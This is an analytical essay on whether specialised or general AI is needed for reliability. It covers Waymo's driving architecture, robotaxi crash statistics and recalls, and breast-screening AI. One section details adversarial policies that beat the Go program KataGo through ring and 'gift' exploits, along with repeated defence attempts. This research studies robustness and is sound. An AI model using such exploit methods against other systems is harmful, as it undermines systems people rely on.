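The *sensor fusion encoder*, the fast part, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects, information about what they are, and *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that the network has learned to use to summarize the scene. The *driving vision-language model* is the slow, Gemini-trained part that supplies the hints. Waymo fine-tuned it on camera data and driving tasks. According to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), it also accepts text prompts, and its outputs include rationales as well as embeddings. The *world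 decoder* takes the results of both and predicts what other road users will do. It also produces detailed maps, proposes paths for the car and generates signals that help check those paths.

The parts exchange both embeddings and structured descriptions, such as objects and lanes. Because the parts pass on embeddings, engineers don't have to decide in advance everything that one part may pass to another, and they can train the whole model together, as in an end-to-end system. The structured descriptions are in a form that engineers and ordinary software can check. For example, the decoder could receive information about an officer both as a box labelled "pedestrian" and as a much richer set of numbers that reflects the uniform and the raised hand.

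Waymo illustrates what the general model adds with the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that uses only free space and traffic rules could drive past. The vision-language model can signal that the scene is dangerous, and the car can then turn around or take another route. People know that fire spreads, that fuel can ignite and that fire engines will need the road, and Gemini learned much the same from material that has little to do with driving.

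The model's hint can be as simple as "avoid this road". Waymo could also train a specialised detector for burning vehicles, and one that prompted a detour would work as well in this case. But engineers would have to anticipate each hazard, including burning vehicles, fallen power lines and leaking tankers. A general model may respond sensibly to all of these without separate preparation, which would matter most if the long tail contains a million kinds of event. The example supports the second step of the five-step argument only to this extent. Waymo offers it as an illustration, not a measured result, and does not report how often the model's hints improve a path.

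### Teachers, students and the training loop

The full models are too large to run in a car, or to run efficiently over hundreds of millions of simulated miles. Waymo therefore adapts the Foundation Model into three large *teacher* models, a driver, a simulator and a critic. It then trains a smaller *student* model to reproduce each teacher's outputs, a process called *distillation*. The student driver has the same structure as the Foundation Model and runs in the car.

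The simulator provides the closed-loop tests that ChauffeurNet had shown to be necessary. One component, the Waymo World Model, builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as video, so it can show the driving software an elephant or a tornado as the car's sensors would record it. Engineers can also change what the car did in a recorded event and see what might have followed, such as whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. This takes a causal model of traffic, because the recording only shows what followed from the car's actual choice.

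Other researchers doubt that it is safe to train driving systems in a generated world. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University says that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every hazard, and asks where the "ground truth" is when one AI system trains another. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, says that companies do not test these models enough. Waymo points to its safety record on real roads. Its rival Waabi cites a realism score of 99.7 percent, from its own method of comparing how its software drives in simulation and in reality. A high average score is weak evidence of realism in rare events, because they contribute little to the average.

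The critic looks for poor driving, such as harsh braking and illegal manoeuvres, in simulation and in recordings from the road. In simulation the driver learns by reinforcement learning. The cycle for recordings is slower. When the critic flags a poor decision, Waymo generates a better alternative and adds it to the training data, and the new version goes through simulation and a safety review before release. This resembles DAgger on a large scale, with software replacing the expert who says what the car should have done. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars now produce far more driving of their own, so the data contains the situations they get into.

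People's recorded movements don't fully express what they want. Rewards and rankings also address this problem, which corrective data leaves open. Vanhoucke's slides show a traffic model that came too close to pedestrians when it had learned only to copy recorded movement, but yielded to them after further training on ranked examples. Whether such training gives a driving system its own goals is a separate question from how well it drives.

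Waymo's driver, simulator and critic all come from the same Foundation Model, so the critic is not a fully independent check on the driver, though Waymo describes it as a way to keep the driver from "grading its own homework". If the model represents some kind of scene incorrectly, the simulator may generate it wrongly, the driver may mishandle it and the critic may fail to flag the mistake. Real driving and human review provide a more independent check, but only on situations that actually occur.

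### The validation layer

Waymo's cars also carry a *validation layer*, a separate component that checks each path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. It can block a path that would cause a collision even if the large model rates it highly. This task is narrower than driving, because the layer only has to recognise bad paths, not find good ones.

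Fixed limits would not stop a car from driving past a burning vehicle if its path satisfied every physical limit and traffic law. They can also block the right path. If an officer waves a car through a red light, a layer that always enforces red lights would keep the car at the junction. To allow the exception, the layer needs much of the understanding that made the large model necessary. Waymo's layer is itself based on AI and uses techniques from reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Adding such techniques makes the layer more useful in unusual scenes but harder to verify.

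The layer's independence also depends on its inputs. The world decoder generates signals for checking paths, and Waymo says the model's structured descriptions help with validation. If the layer relied only on these outputs, it would also miss any object the model missed.

### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. He argues that even the best models still "hallucinate", and that a car cannot reload a bad answer as a chatbot user can. Waymo also objects that it is hard to tell how a network that turns pixels directly into steering reaches its decisions.

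Elluswamy favors end-to-end driving because he thinks people cannot write down what they want a car to do. His main example is a large puddle in the car's lane. Drivers should normally stay out of the oncoming lane, but if the road ahead is visibly empty, using it briefly may be better than driving through the water. In two other examples, one Tesla waits for chickens to cross, including one that lags behind, and another goes around geese resting in a puddle. He thinks it would be hopeless to program such judgements one by one. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him calling these judgements "mini-trolley problems" and saying that networks learn human values from human data.

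Human data also contains bad values. In his 2026 talk, Elluswamy said that some people drive dangerously for no good reason. Someone still has to choose which examples the network should copy, or reward better driving afterwards, which brings back part of the problem of stating what people want.

He also says that Tesla's software drove in China before the company had any Chinese data to train it on, and shows it backing up along a mountain road to let another car pass. This is some evidence that a network trained on driving can learn skills that transfer between countries. But he presented selected videos, which reveal little about how often the software fails and do not show whether the network needed knowledge from outside driving.

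Each company mostly criticises designs that its rivals no longer use. Elluswamy's puddle example is a strong objection to hand-written rules and fixed interfaces, but Waymo's decoder learns to choose paths and receives embeddings as well as labels. Waymo's complaint about black boxes applies best to a network that outputs only steering and acceleration, and Tesla's network has many other outputs. Those outputs help engineers only if they reflect what the network uses to steer. They could correctly show that cones are blocking a road even if the network chose its path for some other reason.

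The companies still differ in what can overrule the main network. Tesla puts two computers in each car, each with a copy of the networks, and they check each other. If one fails, the other can drive. This protects well against broken hardware but less well against an error that both copies make. Waymo's validation layer is a different system from the one it checks, so it is more likely to catch such an error. Wayve's approach is less clear. It promotes end-to-end learning, but its funding announcement, published by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, also refers to a "safety-by-design architecture", which suggests that Wayve does not rely on the learned network alone.

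The companies also disagree about sensors and maps. Waymo considers lidar and radar essential and uses high-definition maps as an extra source of information, while Tesla relies on cameras. Wayve doesn't use such maps and says its software works with any set of sensors. These choices are separate from the choice of end-to-end training, since an end-to-end network could also use lidar data. If a camera-only car fails in fog, the cause may be the cameras rather than how its developers trained the network.

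All three companies have a commercial interest in the design they defend. Waymo has spent more than 15 years on its approach, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start. Tesla has sold more than a million cars that depend on cameras, and Elluswamy told his audience to "definitely buy a Tesla". Wayve needs carmakers to believe that one model can serve them all. A fair test would run both designs on the same roads with the same sensors, but none appears in the companies' own material. Their crash records can't show which design is better either, because they come from different roads and different amounts of supervision.

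### General and specialised parts

Waymo's system draws on general models in two places, the vision-language model and the simulator.

| Part of Waymo's system | What it draws on | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion encoder | Driving data from cameras, lidar and radar | Smaller version in the car |
| Vision-language model | Gemini's general knowledge, adapted to driving | Smaller version in the car, giving hints |
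| World decoder | The outputs of the two parts above | Smaller version in the car |
| Validation layer | Physical limits and traffic laws, with some learned reasoning | In the car |
| World Model for simulation | Genie 3's general knowledge, adapted to driving | Outside the car |
| Critic | The Foundation Model, adapted to judging driving | Outside the car |

The entries for the first three parts are based on Waymo's statement that its onboard system mirrors the structure of the Foundation Model. Tesla's division is simpler: the whole driving network is in the car, and the world simulator is outside it. Elluswamy describes the same approach as a basis for humanoid robots, but the version in the car controls only the car.

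Waymo says that distillation transfers the teachers' "rich world understanding" to the student, but the student needs only the knowledge that helps it match the teachers' driving. It may keep the fact that a burning vehicle is dangerous but lose the instructions for treating a burn, much as Drexler imagined a translator that uses chemistry only to translate. Waymo's design therefore uses the most general models mainly before the trip begins, and the car runs a smaller system specialised for driving.

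## The safety record of driverless cars, 2020 to 2026

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates on its safety pages that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. In November 2026 California banned these cars from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

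### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. Companies must report even slight contact that causes damage, and in 41 percent of Waymo's collisions with vehicles and objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such minor collisions to the police, so comparing all collisions would be unfair to Waymo. The company focuses instead on crashes with more serious outcomes.

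The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and leave out freeways.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
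| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, where average drivers would have had about 1,024. They also imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive, because people crash more often in dense districts. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five. If the fleet has one injury crash per million miles, its rate is 67 percent below the unadjusted benchmark and 80 percent below the adjusted one.

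Waymo also raises the human injury figure to account for crashes that are never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two outcomes in the table.

The comparison uses crashed vehicles per mile, rather than crashes per mile, for both robotaxis and human drivers. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company knows only how often its own cars crash. Comparing that rate with human crashes per mile would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look twice as dangerous.

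*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is a peer-reviewed version of the method that covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. Waymo now applies the method to almost five times that distance. The current figures show 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, and this type accounts for almost half of the total reduction. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 against a benchmark of 169. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

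Much of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from avoiding crashes in common conflicts, such as two cars crossing paths. Its cars monitor every direction at once and have no driver who could be drunk, so they can avoid many of these crashes without understanding anything unusual.

### Criticism of the benchmark

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, but few of the miles can have come from there because Waymo did not open its Austin service to the public until 2025. Waymo itself now reports 84 percent fewer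 injury crashes over 21 million miles in Austin.

The percentage reductions depend heavily on the human benchmark. Across five cities, Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the difference between a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and a 65 percent reduction in Los Angeles comes from the human figures.

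The benchmark also describes the average driver, including people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Unimpaired drivers would need an injury-crash rate below a fifth of the average to do better than Waymo, which seems unlikely. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more night driving than people do, the comparison favors human drivers.

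Quartz (2026) reports that outside analysts see two limits in Waymo's safety record. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, and they have driven few miles relative to how rarely catastrophic crashes happen. US traffic causes a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. With so few expected deaths, a difference would be hard to detect.

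The comparison omits other harms. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* notes that such obstructions rarely appear in the federal crash data. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. This is reasonable because police records of human crashes also leave out untouched vehicles.

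### Early failures

The best-known failure of the period involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up the business. Clearing the road after a collision is usually a good rule, but it was disastrous here because the software did not register that someone was under the car.

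Waymo's early recalls concerned simpler faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 cars that Waymo recalled after a collision with a utility pole. Waymo changed both the software and the map. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars whose software could drive them into chains and gates. This fault resembles that of the imaginary fleet that had never encountered a chain across a street. Patches work well for such faults because a pole or a chain is an obstacle wherever it stands.

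### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release that reached most of the fleet that month changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to let the bus through.

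Police issued 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, and there were no collisions. By November 17 Waymo had updated every affected car with software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over waiting for the red lights. In December it formally recalled 3,067 of the cars.

The cars could have avoided this mistake without broad understanding. They had recognised the buses, the law can be stated in one sentence, and the fix was to rank one rule above another. Human drivers, though, do not need to be told which rule takes priority, because they know that children may be crossing.

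In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's remedy for the school-bus violations had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. School officials had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

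The fact that most of the violations came after the update is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months and up to a year of driving followed the update. Even if the update had cut the rate of violations by 80 percent, a fleet of constant size would have had more violations in the following year than in those two months. NHTSA's inquiry is also meant to find out what caused the later incidents.

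### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered scheduled construction zones on April 11 and April 19, 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding another hazard, or both.

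Waymo restricted freeway trips again and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, prioritised them over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff help more. It resumed freeway trips on June 25.

The cars were soon entering closed lanes again. Rivers reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*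 reports that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market, its second such halt of the year in California. The state's ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents in its November recall caused no collisions or injuries. As a provisional remedy, it is keeping its whole fleet off freeways.

A map update would probably have prevented the Phoenix entries, because road agencies plan such closures in advance. Cones are harder to deal with, since a crew can lay them out in many ways and move them overnight. But cones, signs and barriers come in standard forms, and recognising them takes only knowledge of roadworks, which is much narrower than knowledge of the world. These failures therefore give only modest support to the second step of the five-step argument.

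The construction-zone entries are stronger evidence about patching. There were 13 in the 38 days up to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days up to November 9. The rate per freeway mile may still have fallen a good deal, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the first period and the fleet has grown since. But engineers knew exactly what kind of event they had to fix, had recordings of 13 examples and a simulator, and did not fix all of it. Construction zones, which a human driver sees as one kind of event, may be many kinds to the software, so correcting some would leave the others.

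The entries also came in groups, with five cars on one day in April and seven on one day in May. When the next car arrives before the mistake has been corrected, Drexler's hope that only one car in a fleet would have to make it fails. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat the mistake, whereas a line of human drivers would probably include some who noticed the closure. A simple alert that closed the road to the rest of the fleet after the first entry would help and would require no understanding of construction.

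### Police and floods

Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which police drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. According to Rivers, the car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

This traffic break is the best example in the record of a situation that requires understanding what people intend. The road ahead of the police was open, and passing a slow vehicle is normally allowed, but a driver who has never encountered a traffic break can work out that the officers want everyone to stay behind them. Still, traffic breaks are a routine police technique, so Waymo could collect examples and train its cars to recognise them. Once a car recognises a traffic break, it only has to stay behind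 the police.

The November recall over officers at intersections followed a collision involving an officer who was temporarily obstructed, Claims Journal reported. If the car moved because it could no longer detect the officer, it needed a more basic ability, which is to remember that a person who goes out of sight is still there. Infants acquire this very small part of a world model in their first year.

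NHTSA records that in April 2026 a driverless car on a flooded road detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. As with the school buses, the car detected what mattered but gave it too little weight. The same may be true of the cones in May.

Engineers can correct the weights one pair at a time, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and fifty considerations make 1,225 pairs. A fixed ranking of considerations will also sometimes be wrong, since a car should enter a closed, empty lane if that is the only way to avoid a truck. Weighing familiar considerations in an unfamiliar combination is much of what people mean by common sense, so these failures are better evidence for the second step than any gap in what the cars can recognise.

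### Tesla and the rule of three

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. In July 2026 its AI chief told investors that the robotaxi fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

A statistical shortcut called the *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the incident rate when a fleet has driven *N* miles without an incident. Suppose incidents happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The probability of none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*), which is about 5 percent when *rN* is 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*N*, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance. Statisticians call 3/*N* a 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

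The bound for 380,000 miles is one incident per 127,000 miles. Average drivers in Waymo's benchmark have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles, so Tesla's incident-free record is compatible with a rate twice as high. An average driver would have about a 24 percent chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash. Tesla would have needed about 800,000 incident-free miles to show that it was better than average on injuries, and about 14 million to show the same for serious injuries. All this assumes that "notable", the word Tesla chose, would include every injury crash.

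The rule applies to Waymo too. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it has had none in either city. Its 67 million miles in Los Angeles are enough to rule out a rate above 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. Its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta rule out only rates above 0.35, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta result alone is weak evidence that Waymo is safer there.

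On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. Cybercabs had eight crashes in the next two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with injuries happened in faster tests with a test driver in the car.

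Four crashes raise the upper bound on the crash rate from 3/*N* to about 9.2/*N*, but the bound can't be calculated without knowing *N*, the distance the Cybercabs drove. There is also no good human benchmark for bumps at 8 km/h, which is why Waymo concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

The federal inquiries are at an early stage. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened on the day of the launch and examines how Tesla certified a car without conventional controls as meeting federal safety standards. In October the agency began to review a petition, described in its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), that alleges speeding in those zones. The petition is based on four reports, three of them from social media, and none involves a crash. If the allegation is true, a map with school hours or software that reads the signs would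 be enough to fix the fault.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, by the pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026), is more hostile. Motorhead calculates from NHTSA's reports that crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis have risen faster than their mileage, counts five interventions by remote operators, and asks whether the cars work at Level 4. There have been so few crashes that a rising rate could be due to chance, and much of Motorhead's other evidence concerns the supervised system in customers' cars, not the robotaxis.

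### Karpathy's nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work from 2017 to 2022, described the slow progress towards reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine. The second nine is 99 percent, the third is 99.9 percent, and each one takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there, and said more remained.

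He also recalled a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, but that ride proved little. By the rule of three, ten miles without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one every three miles.

Each additional nine of reliability cuts the failure rate to a tenth. If each nine also takes the same amount of work, a system that fails once in 1,000 trips is only halfway through the work of getting to one failure in a million, although it has already eliminated 99.9 percent of its failures. Karpathy's rule of thumb, which he drew from experience, is more hopeful than Bar-Hillel's view that the last few percent of translation would stay out of reach.

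In the long-tail example, each extra nine of reliability takes the same number of miles if all rare events are equally rare. With 1,000 kinds of rare event, each occurring once in 10 million miles, the share of rare events that are new to the fleet falls tenfold with every 23 million miles of driving, so each nine takes 23 million miles. With a million kinds that each occur once in 10 billion miles, each nine takes 23 billion miles. Real events differ in rarity, and a fleet meets the common ones first, so later nines should take more miles than earlier ones unless the system generalises better as it learns. Waymo's cars have repeatedly entered work zones, as one would expect if the fleet has reached the part of the tail where each nine takes many more miles.

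### How a safe average can hide these failures

Waymo's total grew by roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or about four million a week. At that pace, its cars drove some 22 million miles during the 40 days with 11 closed-lane incidents. They would have had about 15 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 83 for average drivers. If one in ten closed-lane entries had injured someone, Waymo's figure would have risen to about 16.

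If a car had badly hurt a road worker, Waymo's serious-injury crashes would have risen from three to four, and the reduction would have fallen from 95 percent to 93. The averages could therefore hardly have revealed the danger that California's regulators acted on.

This record gives considerable support to the view that specialised systems are enough. A machine that cannot hold a conversation or plan a holiday avoids injuries far better than the average driver, so that standard of reliability does not require general intelligence. When the cars failed on freeways, Waymo and the state withdrew them from those roads, the sort of restriction that critics of the first step recommend. However, Waymo's design includes parts that learned from general models, and nobody has separated their contribution, so the record is not a pure test of this view.

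Those who think reliability takes broad understanding can answer that the standard is too low, because an average driver is a poor guide to what people can do in an unfamiliar scene. Most people, for example, manage a traffic break without training. They can add that the freeway ban avoided the problem only by ending the service, and that Waymo's first attempt at a real repair lasted a few months. But they cannot assume that more general knowledge would have prevented the failures. Waymo's published design already gives the car hints from a model trained with Gemini, and its cars still drove between the cones. The recall documents do not show whether the model missed the closure or the planner gave the model's hints too little weight.

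## Specialised and general systems compared outside driving, 2022 to 2026

Go programs, breast-screening software and household robots add to the evidence from driving. People control the inputs to these systems to different degrees. The rules of Go are fixed, but the opponent's moves are not known in advance. Clinics all take the X-ray images for screening software in much the same way. A household robot may encounter almost anything on a kitchen counter.

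### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

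Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the *adversary*, to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's internal settings and could only make legal moves. It learned only from its own side of each game, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it.

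The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The team then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost the next 1,000 games.

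When the team repeated the training against the repaired program, a new adversary found a deeper weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

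People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Such rings rarely form in ordinary games, so this worst case hardly showed in KataGo's average results. An opponent who can create a ring in every game wins nearly every time.

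### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began training it on some games that started from positions containing rings, 0.08 percent of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. They ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's original convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns to use local patterns to judge whether a group is safe, and that this fails for large groups. If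 so, a different type of network might not share the weakness.

| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
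| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The first three results come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues, whose summary *Beyond the Board* gives the 27 percent figure. The rows do not form a trend, because the teams trained a different adversary for most of them and used different amounts of computing power on each.

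The defences did make attacks require more resources. One newly trained adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version when it searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when the nine-round version searched 4,096. Searching more also helped the original KataGo, although searching 10 million positions can take a good home computer over an hour per move.

Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, which differed in size and in the arrangement of the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can teach a novice the defence in a few words. KataGo seems to have learned many separate cases that a person would treat as one. Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones may have a similar cause.

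The team also found a new weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating an earlier position would then prevent it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

In the nine-round experiment, training KataGo to resist known attacks took one-eighteenth of the computing power used to find them.

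### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Work on blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a page of specially trained versions. It also describes a failure that occurs without a hostile opponent, in which the official networks begin to play "nonsensically" on boards with sides more than 30 points long (the standard board is 19 by 19). A volunteer spent months training a version that plays well on these boards. The rules were the same, so the change in board size was enough to take a superhuman program outside its competence.

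In the summer of 2026 KataGo moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reported that KataGo misread complicated fights less often after the change, but did not report results against ring attacks. The new networks may be more robust than the transformer program of 2024, which was weaker than KataGo, but that program's 78 percent loss rate is a reason to test them first.

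That July the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (信報, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). Shin began each game with a two-stone advantage and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the advantage at about 17 points and describes how Shin used a long opening sequence to leave KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, both less than his head start. The best human player therefore still needs a head start to beat KataGo by playing well, whereas Pelrine had beaten a KataGo bot while giving it nine stones.

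These results support the first step of the five-step argument, because they show that a system can perform excellently on average and still fail badly in new situations. They support the second step much less. A person who sees that the ring is in danger uses only a simple idea about surrounded stones that applies to any shape, and no knowledge from outside Go. KataGo needed to generalise better within its task. General systems have not solved the problem either. Tseng and colleagues point out that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to defeat them.

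### Breast screening

Breast screening involves no opponent, and clinics control the input closely. Staff take standard X-ray views of each breast, and the decision is always whether to call the woman back for more tests. In many countries two radiologists read every examination.

A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with the help of Transpara, a convolutional network for mammograms. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software rated the risk of cancer in each examination. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions.

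Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for standard double reading, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The first safety analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

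The remaining cancers are *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings. They were 12 percent less common with AI support, but the difference could be due to chance. The final figures imply that for every 100 cancers in the standard group, the AI-supported group had about 21 more at screening and only about three fewer between screenings. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent therefore overstates how many dangerous cancers the software helped to catch in time.

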